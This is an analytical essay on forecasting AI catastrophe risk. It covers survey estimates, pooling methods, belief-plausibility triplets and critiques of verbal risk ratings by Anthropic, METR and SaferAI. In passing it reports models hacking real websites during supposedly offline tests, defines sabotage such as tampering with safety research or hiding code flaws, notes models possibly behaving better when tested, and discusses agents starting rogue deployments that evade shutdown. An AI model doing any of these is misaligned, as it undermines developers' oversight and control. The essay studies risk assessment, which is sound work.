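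The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and had them work through their differences. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 and the sceptical group 0.12%. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Andrew Lohn (2026), a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains that the concerned group pointed out that more intelligent species had driven less intelligent ones to extinction, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, and new facts about AI will not easily settle a dispute over how far to trust such arguments.

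*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) offers a simpler explanation for the disagreement. "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. In the paper's survey, the AI experts who knew least about safety research were also the least worried. This could mean that learning about the risk makes people worry, or that worried people read more about it.

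Estimates also depend on who takes part. In a discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, readers noted that 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Concern about AI is common in that movement. About half of the experts also dropped out. The experts' 3% estimate may therefore reflect the views of those who finish such tournaments more than those of AI experts in general. An even more selected group, 59 people invited to a summit on existential risk in February 2026, gave a median estimate of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100.

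### Newer surveys

Recent surveys ask about less extreme events, and superforecasters can give these higher probabilities than experts do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Superforecasters therefore do not simply think AI is safe, but they give the very worst outcomes lower probabilities than experts do.

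In the same survey, the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progress is slow until 2030, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. Some of the disagreement about catastrophe may therefore be disagreement about how capable AI will become, which forecasters will be able to check much sooner.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports far higher numbers. The researchers asked 272 experts about 24 risks over three rounds, showing them each other's reasons between rounds. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilization. If companies and governments carry on as they are, the panel's mean probability that AI with dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe by late 2030 was 21.5%,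 with a 95% interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. The mean probability of a catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. If those 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by then would be 85% or more.

The risks overlap, so the implied probability is lower, but the figures are still hard to reconcile with the institute's. Its experts gave the smaller event a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happens at all, a 25% chance of happening by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 16% by 2031, less than Saeri and colleagues' panel gave to a single risk. Part of the gap comes from comparing a mean with medians, and part from Saeri and colleagues counting intangible harms. They warn that their figures summarize what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. As in the biological risk survey, the interval does not show how widely the experts disagreed.

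### How the wording changes the answer

The largest known effect of wording comes from the tournament's companion survey of the public. As the blogger titotal recounts in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, 912 college graduates gave a median estimate of 2% for the chance of extinction caused by AI by 2100. In a follow-up, the institute listed the odds of some unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, then asked people to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower.

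The institute changed both the examples and the format, so either could be responsible. Percentages may also mislead in the other direction, since people rarely use them for anything below 1%. One of the institute's employees expected experts and superforecasters to be less sensitive to the format, which seems likely. But if the format changed their answers by even a factor of ten, that change would exceed the gap between the two groups' medians.

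Specialists' forecasts can also be inconsistent when a question is asked in different ways. The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines will outperform people at every task by 2047. For automating every occupation, the 50% date was 2116, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. The researchers' median probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5% when the question covered any advance in AI, but 10% when it covered only a failure to control AI, which is a narrower event and should be less likely.

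Even the answers to a carefully designed question can be misreported. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. As titotal shows in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the institute had instead asked experts what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of the previous five years.

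The probability of rapid progress is different from the share of a panel expected to say it happened. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to recognize it if it happens and 20% to call progress rapid even if it doesn't. The expected share of the panel is then 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or 36%. The institute had asked about a share of people because it can check that answer in 2030, whereas nobody can check what an expert believed. It corrected the report, but at least one respondent had misread the question, so nobody can be sure what the 23% measures.

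### Pooling several forecasts

A report that gives one number for a group of forecasters has to combine their answers. Four members of Samotsvety (2024), a forecasting team with a strong record, put the chance of a third world war at 10%, 10%, 40% and 12%. The arithmetic mean is 18%, the median is 11%, and the geometric mean, which the team used, is 15%. The three results are fairly close because only one forecast is far from the others.

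They agree much less when a group has two camps. Suppose 21 people answer, some giving 20% and the rest 0.12%, the figures from the adversarial collaboration. The table shows what happens if one person changes sides:

| Pooling rule | 11 people at 20%, 10 at 0.12% | 10 people at 20%, 11 at 0.12% |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 20% | 0.12% |
| Ordinary mean | 10.5% | 9.6% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.9% | 1.5% |

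When one person changes their mind, the median falls by a factor of more than 160. The two means hardly change, but nobody in the group believes either figure. A reader who sees "10%" may picture a group of moderately worried people, when nobody in the group is moderately worried. Only the individual answers, or a chart of them, would show the two camps.

The choice of rule has a similar effect on the real data. If the tournament's forecasts of extinction from AI are expressed as yearly risks, their ordinary mean is 0.12%, their median 0.013% and their geometric mean 0.0055%, so the highest is about 22 times the lowest. These figures leave out the seven answers of exactly zero. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, whatever the other participants answered.

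The best way to combine forecasts depends partly on whether the forecasters have seen the same evidence. If two experts have read the same articles and give 15% and 20%, a figure in between, such as 17%, is sensible. If each has separate evidence, the combined figure can lie outside that range. Suppose both started at 50% and revised their estimates to 15% and 20% based on their own evidence. A reader who also started at 50% and saw both sets of evidence should end up at about 4%. If both experts had instead started at 10%, each would have found evidence that the risk is higher, and the combined figure would be about 28%. The same two forecasts can therefore justify 4%, 17% or 28%, and forecasters seldom report their starting estimates.

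### The case against using the numbers in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor are concerned about governments acting on forecasts of extinction, but they don't object to such forecasts as an academic exercise or to companies using them. They argue that the state in a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. A government that stops developers from releasing AI models openly, for example, disadvantages everyone who would have benefited, and it owes those people an explanation. Citing a forecaster's estimate of 10% is not enough unless the forecaster can justify that number.

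They then consider how a forecaster might justify a probability to a sceptic. Most risk estimates rely on a reference class, a set of similar past events. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and choosing a different set might change the estimate by 20%. For AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these helps much in judging whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or keep control of it.

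A reliable theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No large asteroid has hit the Earth in recorded history, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can also use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests. Forecasters have no comparable theory for AI. Some assume that human-level AI needs about as much computation as a human brain, but this assumption is much less reliable and does not address loss of control.

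Without similar cases or a theory, forecasters have only their own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor read the explanations that tournament participants gave and found speculation that anyone could have offered, such as AI cooling the planet to make computers run faster. They do not blame the forecasters, who had little evidence. But they think that turning a vague fear into a number, which a policymaker then turns back into a vague fear, achieves nothing. They give the example of Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself a techno-optimist because her estimate was only 15%.

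The argument that there is too little evidence to give a probability is strongest against a single number for extinction. It is weaker against estimates that divide the risk into parts, because some of those parts can be checked against evidence. In the biological risk surveys, experts tied their forecasts to results that researchers could measure, and many revised them after the laboratory trial reported its results.

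### Whether a track record can expose exaggerated risks

People often trust a forecaster who cannot explain an estimate but has been right before. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record does not justify this trust for estimates of extinction risk, partly because skill at predicting elections may not carry over, and partly because exaggerating rare risks barely worsens a forecaster's score.

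They illustrate the second point with two imaginary forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they forecast. Those probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that G never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts for F, the better forecaster, to have a 95% chance of getting the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score, which averages the squared errors.

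The difference is so small because the two disagree only about events with a true chance below 1%, which make up one in a hundred questions. Even on those, G's error is less than one percentage point, and squaring it makes it tiny. Luck on the other questions has a much larger effect on the scores.

Those enormous totals apply only if F and G forecast different events. If both answer the same questions, their scores are identical wherever they agree, so the luck on those questions cancels out and about 100,000 questions would be enough. If every question also concerned an event with a true chance below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. A larger exaggeration would show up even sooner. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events whose true chance is one in a million, their forecasts imply that three should happen on average, with only a 5% chance that none do.

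If someone collected several hundred suitable questions, a good test could reveal a tendency among forecasters to exaggerate rare risks. Narayanan and Kapoor's more serious objection is that such a test would not show that forecasters also exaggerate the risk of AI extinction.

The evidence so far favours neither camp. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found experts and superforecasters about equally accurate overall. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, both groups underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more so. At least on AI, this undermines Narayanan and Kapoor's view that superforecasters' estimates deserve more trust than AI experts'. But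 the most and least worried participants had largely agreed about short-term developments, so the results give little evidence about which of them is right.

### Unreliable in both directions

Narayanan and Kapoor think the published estimates are probably too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and people who fear it are more likely to forecast its dangers. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that happens, so a forecaster with a wide range in mind may prefer the upper part of it. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the score rewards forecasters for reporting the mean of that range, when "true belief" might better describe the median. For a single event, though, the mean is the probability to act on, so this incentive is not a bias.

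They discuss the reasons for underestimates only in a footnote, where they call these reasons less persuasive and set them aside. They justify this by arguing that people who want to restrict others' freedom bear the burden of proof.

A reader of the essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary or, as they also claim, likely to increase the risk. They recommend policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible, and the reader asked why policies should not also have to work if the risk is high.

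An unreliable estimate of 10% is no reason to believe the risk is 0.01%. A rule about the burden of proof can determine what a government does while the question is open, but it does not make the risk smaller. The choice of rule also depends on which mistake people consider worse, and someone who fears an irreversible disaster could reasonably place the burden on developers. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about legitimacy still holds, because it concerns what a government owes the people it restricts, whatever the true risk is.

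Another reader raised a problem that affects both high and low estimates. A forecast of extinction normally takes into account whatever people will do to prevent it. If astronomers were sure they could deflect any asteroid, they would put the chance of an impact near zero, but someone would still need to deflect the asteroids. A forecaster can leave human action out of an asteroid estimate, but it is unclear what "no precautions" would mean for AI, since developers make their systems more controllable partly because customers want that. Anyone who gives a low probability therefore needs to state which precautions they are assuming.

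### What numbers are good for

In a longer reply, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus defended giving probabilities even for events without precedent, because people make claims about the future anyway and words such as "negligible" mean different things to different readers. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves remark that Khan's 15% is about a thousand times what they would call techno-optimist, which implies a figure of about 0.015%. Their point would be hard to make as clearly without a number.

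The reply also argues that changes in a forecast are informative. On 15 December 2021, Metaculus forecasters put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine by the end of 2022 at 34%. The forecast was 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while newspapers were still publishing confident articles on both sides. Russia invaded on 24 February. The example is impressive, but it does not quite answer Narayanan and Kapoor, who accept forecasting for geopolitics, where there are many earlier crises to learn from and results arrive within months.

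Probabilities also make reasoning easier to check, as a mistake in the reply itself shows. The reply describes a sceptic who estimates the risk from AI at one in a million and gives a 1% chance to a cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. If the attack happens, the sceptic's estimate rises to one in a thousand. But 1% of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, which is already ten times the sceptic's original estimate of the whole risk. To be consistent, the sceptic's estimate after the attack could be at most one in 10,000. Nobody could have spotted this inconsistency if the reply had used "very unlikely" instead of numbers.

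The Metaculus reply defends probability estimates as a way to reason and to find out where people disagree, but it does not show that they are accurate enough to justify a law. Both sides would probably accept a forecast of a specific, checkable development if it came with reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor favour forecasting AI milestones and economic effects, and the Metaculus reply describes the early signs of a catastrophe as more useful to policymakers than the exact distribution of P(doom).

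### Belief and plausibility

Lohn suggests that some of the disagreement arises because a single probability has to express both how likely an event seems and how much anyone knows about it. He borrows an alternative from evidence theory, also called Dempster–Shafer theory, which the statistician Glenn Shafer set out in a 1976 book.

Imagine a six-sided die of which you have seen only three faces. One has a star, two are blank, and the other three are unknown. Lohn distinguishes three questions about the next roll:

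| Question | Reasoning | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How strong is the evidence for a star? (belief) | One face certainly has a star | 1/6 |
| How likely is a star? (probability) | One of the three faces seen has a star | 1/3 |
| How far could a star still be possible? (plausibility) | Only two faces certainly have none | 4/6 |

Belief is the share of certainty that supports an outcome, and plausibility is one minus the share against it. The difference between them measures ignorance. If all six faces of a die were visible, belief, plausibility and probability would be the same number.

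Lohn records an expert's view as a triplet: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance (I). The three add up to 1. For the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. He converts it to a probability with the formula

*p* = C / (C + N)

which gives 1/3 for the die.

Very different triplets can produce the same probability. An expert with [0.25, 0.75, 0] claims to know everything relevant and thinks there is a 25% chance of catastrophe. An expert with [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] knows almost nothing, but has a third as much evidence for catastrophe as against it. Both experts give a probability of 0.25, but the plausibility of a catastrophe is 0.25 for the first and 0.997 for the second. A policymaker who heard "25%" from both would not realize that a little research might completely change the second expert's mind but not the first's.

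Forecasters who give different probabilities can also have equal belief in a catastrophe. Lohn gives the probabilities of the sceptical and concerned groups in the adversarial collaboration as 0.001 and 0.25. If their belief for catastrophe, belief against it and uncertainty were [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] for the sceptics and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] for the concerned group, they would disagree only about the evidence *against* catastrophe and about how much they don't know. Lohn doubts that this describes the real groups, whose arguments suggest that they also differed in belief, but nobody asked them the questions that would settle it.

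He recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it will not.

### Combining experts who conflict

The method is harder to apply when analysts merge several experts' triplets. Lohn gives the example of two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. An analyst must first decide whether the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance or certainty that no catastrophe will happen. If they represent ignorance, neither expert has any evidence against a catastrophe, but if they represent certainty, the experts' views partly conflict.

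In the second case, the experts agree on catastrophe with weight 0.15 × 0.20, or 0.03, and on no catastrophe with weight 0.85 × 0.80, or 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is conflict. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, giving the triplet [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. Dempster's rule discards it and scales up the rest, giving [0.042, 0.958, 0]. Lohn also tries an intermediate approach, in which the analyst considers each expert only 30% reliable and assigns the other 70% to ignorance. For that case he adds logarithmic pooling, a kind of averaging meant for experts who have seen the same evidence.

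| What the remainder means | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Mostly ignorance (experts 30% reliable) | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Mostly ignorance (experts 30% reliable) | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |
| Mostly ignorance (experts 30% reliable) | Logarithmic pooling | 0.052 | 0.75 |

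The same two opening statements produce beliefs ranging from 3% to 32% and plausibilities ranging from about 4% to 100%. Asking the experts for full triplets would remove the doubt about the remainder, but would still leave a choice between rules. Lohn calls these varied and sometimes strange results an important shortcoming and admits that no rule is always best.

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh described a strange result of Dempster's rule, a method for combining evidence. In an invented version of his example, one investigator is 99% sure that hackers caused a blackout and 1% sure that a faulty cable did. Another is 99% sure that a storm caused it and 1% sure that the cable did. Dempster's rule discards everything they disagree on and assigns 100% to the cable, although both investigators considered that very unlikely. Yager's rule assigns nearly all the weight to "unknown", which is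 more sensible but doesn't much help the electricity company find the cause.

Lohn also concedes that belief and plausibility may be less accurate than probabilities, because forecasters have had more practice and feedback using probabilities. Experts would still be putting numbers on something they may not know. He thinks the main benefit is clearer communication, but the brief includes no test of whether policymakers understand triplets better.

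### What a decision-maker loses without one probability

Belief and plausibility are not enough to decide what to do. In the earlier example, a $20 million precaution against a catastrophe that would cost $1 billion is worth buying if the probability of the catastrophe is above 2%. The expert with the triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] has a belief of 0.1% and a plausibility of 99.7%. If the buyer treats these as lower and upper limits on the probability, which Lohn warns is not always right when experts conflict, the expected loss is between $1 million and $997 million. The buyer still has to decide, and either choice amounts to a bet on whether the probability is above 2%.

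Converting the triplet back to a probability requires another assumption. Lohn's formula leaves out the ignorance and gives 25%. An equally simple method divides the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes and gives 49.9%. For the die, the two methods give 33% and 42%. When the expert knows very little, Lohn's formula is very sensitive to small changes. If certainty of catastrophe rises from 0.001 to 0.002, a change too small for anyone to judge reliably, the probability rises from 25% to 40%.

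People still compare the probability of an AI catastrophe with a threshold for action when a report gives no number. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that 61% of the national security professionals surveyed judged that probability to be at or above their own threshold for pushing to maintain US leadership in AI. Each of them needed at least a rough probability in mind to answer.

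The most useful part of Lohn's proposal therefore works best alongside a probability. If an expert says "25%, and I know almost nothing about this," a buyer has a figure to act on and a reason to pay for research first. The expert can convey much the same thing within ordinary probability theory by saying how far a particular finding would move the estimate, as the 2025 biological risk panel did.

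## Reports that give a verbal rating or only a mechanism

Someone deciding whether to pay for a precaution needs at least a rough idea of how likely the harm is, but some of the most closely read reports on AI risk do not give one. Anthropic rates the risk from its Claude models in words such as "low" or "very low". SaferAI calculated losses for nine kinds of cyberattack, but its executive summary describes how AI helps attackers without quantifying any increase in risk.

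### Anthropic's ratings from October 2025 to August 2026

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gave the first of Anthropic's ratings. It assessed the risk of "sabotage", meaning harmful actions that a misaligned model (one with aims its developers did not intend) takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might tamper with safety research or hide flaws in code to help its successors. Bowman and colleagues called the document a risk report because they were describing the risk as they saw it, not arguing that it was below a preset limit.

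Anthropic has since repeated the exercise for newer models:

| Report | Most capable models covered | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" | Low |

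None of these ratings comes with a probability or a range. thezvi, who reviewed the August report claim by claim in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts that any strict definition separates "very low" from "low" or "medium". In April, Anthropic thought Mythos Preview was riskier than its predecessors but kept the same rating, so readers could not tell whether the risk had grown by 10% or tenfold.

Anthropic also changed what it was rating. In February, it included catastrophes that start with an innocent mistake by a model in a high-stakes situation. By August, it had excluded honest mistakes and sloppy code, according to thezvi. The rating went up even though it no longer covered these, and anyone who reads the four ratings as a trend is comparing somewhat different risks.

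### Why the rating rose in August

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. Its models had hacked real websites during tests that should have had no internet access. thezvi points out that Anthropic did not notice the hacks until events at OpenAI prompted it to search its old records.

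Anthropic added that its arguments "likely still support" the older rating of "very low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The decision divided senior staff, according to a review of the draft that Anthropic had Claude write after giving it access to internal messages and documents.

The incidents were new evidence about whether Anthropic would notice if its models misbehaved, and much of its case depends on having seen nothing worse. The Next Web therefore seems wrong to conclude that Anthropic raised the rating because of uncertainty and not because of new evidence. A developer can reasonably keep its argument and still raise the rating. Suppose, with invented figures, that the risk is 0.1% if an analyst's arguments are sound and 5% if they are flawed. An analyst who is 95% sure of the arguments should put the overall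 risk at about 0.35%. If an unwelcome surprise lowers that confidence to 80%, the overall risk triples to about 1.1%, although the arguments still imply 0.1%. Anthropic appears to reject its own conclusion because it gave a verbal rating instead of numbers that would have shown this reasoning.

The August report comes close to a quantitative model. Anthropic divides the main part of the risk into known misalignment, unknown misalignment that shows up in many situations, and unknown misalignment that shows up only in particular ones. For each, it multiplies the probability that the misalignment exists, the expected harm if it does, and the fraction of that harm that nobody prevents. SaferAI would give each factor a probability distribution. Anthropic describes the factors in words. For example, it judges widespread unknown misalignment "very unlikely" and its harm "somewhat likely" to be mitigated.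 If "very unlikely" means anything from 0.1% to 5%, and "somewhat likely" leaves 30 to 50% of cases unprevented, the chance of unprevented harm is between 0.03% and 2.5%. The top of that range is more than 80 times the bottom, and nobody can check whether the result should be called very low.

thezvi found an inconsistency that numbers would have made obvious. Anthropic separately rates the risk from misalignment that someone creates deliberately as "low". A total cannot be smaller than one of its parts, so the overall risk could not have been "very low" whatever the other arguments showed.

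In the same report, Anthropic raised its February rating for chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". The Next Web explains that for eleven months, filters meant to stop models from helping build biological weapons did not run on some 133 million exchanges with contractors. Anthropic had Claude search those exchanges, and staff who read the most worrying ones found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks the gap very probably did not raise the real-world risk, but also that discovering it makes other undiscovered gaps more likely. This rating rose because a safeguard had been off, while the other rose because of a disputed judgement about how far to trust an argument. Both ratings changed by one word, so readers cannot tell which increase was larger.

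### What METR agreed with

METR has reviewed several of these ratings and agreed with each conclusion, though it often criticized the argument for it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) found the evidence rigorous enough overall. Its main objection was that Claude Opus 4 might be doing significant misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not reveal, which slightly lowered METR's confidence but did not change its verdict. The review uses both "low" and "very low" for the same risk, a difference that made news ten months later.

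In March 2026, METR agreed that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It thought several supporting claims were weak and worried that the model might behave better when it recognizes a test. It also said it was more confident because the public had been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

How strongly those quiet weeks suggest that the model is safe depends on how likely a dangerous model would be to cause a visible incident in that time. Suppose a reviewer starts with a 2% chance that the model is dangerous. If a dangerous model would cause a visible incident within weeks half the time, and a safe one never would, the quiet weeks lower the chance to about 1%. If a dangerous model would usually wait, causing an incident in that time only 5% of the time, the chance falls only to about 1.9%. METR's wording does not show which of these assumptions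 is closer to its view.

METR was more critical in May, when it reviewed a different part of Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Part of its evidence was a survey of how its staff used the models. METR objected to the small sample and to the coarseness and framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought the argument overlooked the danger that AI could substantially speed up AI research before fully automating it.

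METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. METR accepted it because its own tests suggested that the model could not do such research, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also lists evidence that METR has seen and the public has not, including an internal review and some results from Anthropic's monitoring. Someone who hears only that METR agreed will probably assume that Anthropic's argument persuaded METR, when METR reached the conclusion for other reasons.

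The pattern recurred in October 2026, when METR reviewed the August rating for misalignment. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi writes that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

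The reason for a "low" rating affects how long the rating will last, but the word alone doesn't indicate the reason. If the risk is low because models have limited ability, it will rise as they improve, unless safeguards or training improve enough to compensate.

Agreement on a word is also weaker than agreement on a number. Anthropic might privately put the risk at 0.05% and METR at 0.5%, and both could call it low. METR's 2025 review recommended identifying the evidence that, if wrong, would change the conclusion, which would help even without numbers.

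### METR's own conclusion in words

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) also gives its assessment in words. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored them. METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents "plausibly" had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it highly robust against attempts to find it and shut it down.

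METR's *Progress Report* (2026) presents this conclusion as bounding the risk, and it does set a limit on what the agents could do. If METR is right, nobody needed to fear in March 2026 that a hidden group of agents would survive a determined effort to remove it.

The conclusion does not limit the probability of harm in the same way. It is equally consistent with a 0.01% chance and a 1% chance that a rogue deployment leads to a disaster. If the disaster would cost $100 billion, the expected loss is $10 million in the first case and $1 billion in the second. A company could reasonably ignore the first risk and reorganize its security because of the second. To turn METR's finding into a probability, a reader would have to estimate how likely the agents were to try and how much damage a small deployment could do before someone stopped it.

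METR discloses pressures on its wording. Companies could withdraw without anyone being told, and METR tried not to invite obvious comparisons between them. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and did not consider important to its assessment. METR does not cite any of this as a reason for using words rather than numbers, but a probability for each company would have invited those comparisons.

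METR did give a range for its later estimate of the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, which it could base on years of test scores. It has no comparable record of rogue deployments, so any probability would be mostly judgement. Still, METR expects the possible robustness of such deployments to increase "substantially" within months. Without a scale, it will be hard to tell later whether that forecast was right.

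### Present models and the next decade

Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's alignment science team and helped review Bowman and colleagues' report before publication. In September 2026 the Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that he personally put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10%. He also judged current models to be low-risk.

The two views are compatible because they cover different periods and different AI systems. Anthropic's August report covers models that existed on 15 July 2026. It considers whether their misalignment could carry over into later models, but not what much more capable models might do by themselves. Hubinger's estimate covers every model that anyone builds in the next ten years.

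Suppose, for illustration, that AI has a 0.01% chance of causing extinction this year, and the chance doubles every year. Over ten years the total is about 10%, with about half of it in the tenth year. Someone who believed these figures could call today's models low-risk and still be very worried about the next decade. The two statements would conflict only if Hubinger expected much of the danger to come from models already in use.

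The two estimates also cover different events. Anthropic's rating concerns catastrophes caused by misalignment, which need not kill everyone, while extinction could also result from people deliberately using AI as a weapon. A newspaper that printed "low" next to "above 10%" without the dates and definitions would make one of the sources look dishonest. thezvi would have liked Anthropic to assess the risk from future models too, which would make the estimates somewhat easier to compare.

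### A summary that gives the direction but not the size

The executive summary of *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* is close to a mechanism-only write-up, meaning one that explains how a model or a harm works but not how large the result is. It reports that the AI of late 2025 increased the expected loss in seven of nine scenarios, that the loss would be "significantly higher" still if AI could solve every task in the benchmarks, and that AI helps with both the quantity and the quality of attacks. Readers can't tell from the summary whether a typical increase was 3% or threefold, or that the expected loss fell in the other two scenarios.

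A count of the scenarios in which AI raises the risk does not establish that the total risk has risen. Suppose each of the nine scenarios has a baseline loss of $100 million a year. If AI raises the loss by 5% in seven of them and halves it in the other two, the total falls from $900 million to $835 million. SaferAI's actual results do not follow this pattern, but someone who read only the summary could not rule it out.

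SaferAI does not directly explain why it left out the sizes. It again warns against basing decisions on the exact numbers, because AI risk modelling is a very young science and its method has many limitations. This caution is well founded, given where most of the estimates came from.

But the same summary offers the work to people who would need the sizes. SaferAI hopes that regulators will use such models to set limits on expected harm, and that AI companies will use them when deciding whether to release a system. It also criticizes AI companies' usual practice of testing for a dangerous ability and adding safeguards if a model has it. SaferAI argues that this process doesn't measure the risk itself, so nobody can know how much the safeguards reduce it or whether they are enough. People who read only SaferAI's summary have much the same problem, because it doesn't give the sizes.

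The full report contains the numbers, and SaferAI gives a good reason for publishing them. Experts can identify exactly where they disagree with a specific figure and correct it, which they cannot do with a purely verbal assessment. However, the people making decisions are the most likely to read only the summary, so they may miss the numbers.

### The case for withholding numbers

A wide numerical range tells readers more than a verbal rating. "Between 0.01% and 1%" shows a hundredfold uncertainty and still rules out 10%, while "very low" doesn't clearly rule out anything because people attach very different numbers to it. The usual argument for words is that a number looks more precise than it is. For example, 0.3% can look like a measurement when it is one person's guess. This is a good reason to avoid single precise figures, but it doesn't apply to wide ranges.

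Half a century ago, nuclear engineers debated whether to estimate risks they didn't yet know how to quantify. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* recounts that in 1966 experts realized a meltdown in a large reactor could break through its containment barriers. US regulators could no longer call a severe accident impossible and had to argue that it was improbable enough, which required estimating probabilities. When work began on WASH-1400, the study meant to produce those estimates, one adviser asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Critics attacked the results when they appeared in 1975, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected some of them in 1979.

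The doubters were therefore partly right, but because the study stated its assumptions, reviewers could object to particular data, modelling choices and uncertainty estimates. AI analysts have no blueprint, so their first estimates will probably be worse than the nuclear engineers' were. This makes it more important that others can find the mistakes.

Another worry is anchoring, where people's estimates stay close to the first figure they see. If Anthropic published 0.5%, outside reviewers might adjust that figure slightly instead of forming their own view. But a verbal rating could have a similar effect. METR begins its reviews with Anthropic's rating and then states whether it agrees. Reviewers could guard against anchoring by writing down an estimate before they see the company's, much as SaferAI had its experts answer alone before talking to each other.

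Companies also have reason to fear how journalists would report a number. "Anthropic admits 1% risk of catastrophe" would spread much further than any explanation of the 1%, and several newspapers mixed up the dates in the AI Futures Project's forecasts. But using a verbal rating did not protect Anthropic from this kind of coverage in August. Axios ran a headline about rising risks. The Next Web, which considered the missing biological filters more serious, complained that most coverage led with the misalignment rating. It then wrote that Anthropic had "raised the number", although Anthropic had changed only a word.

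### What readers lose

Without numbers, people cannot tell whether they disagree about the risk or about what the words mean. For example, thezvi would be inclined to call the misalignment risk "medium" where Anthropic calls it "low", but they may have quite different probabilities in mind, or the same one. The problem would be worse for a regulator comparing two companies that each rated their own models "low".

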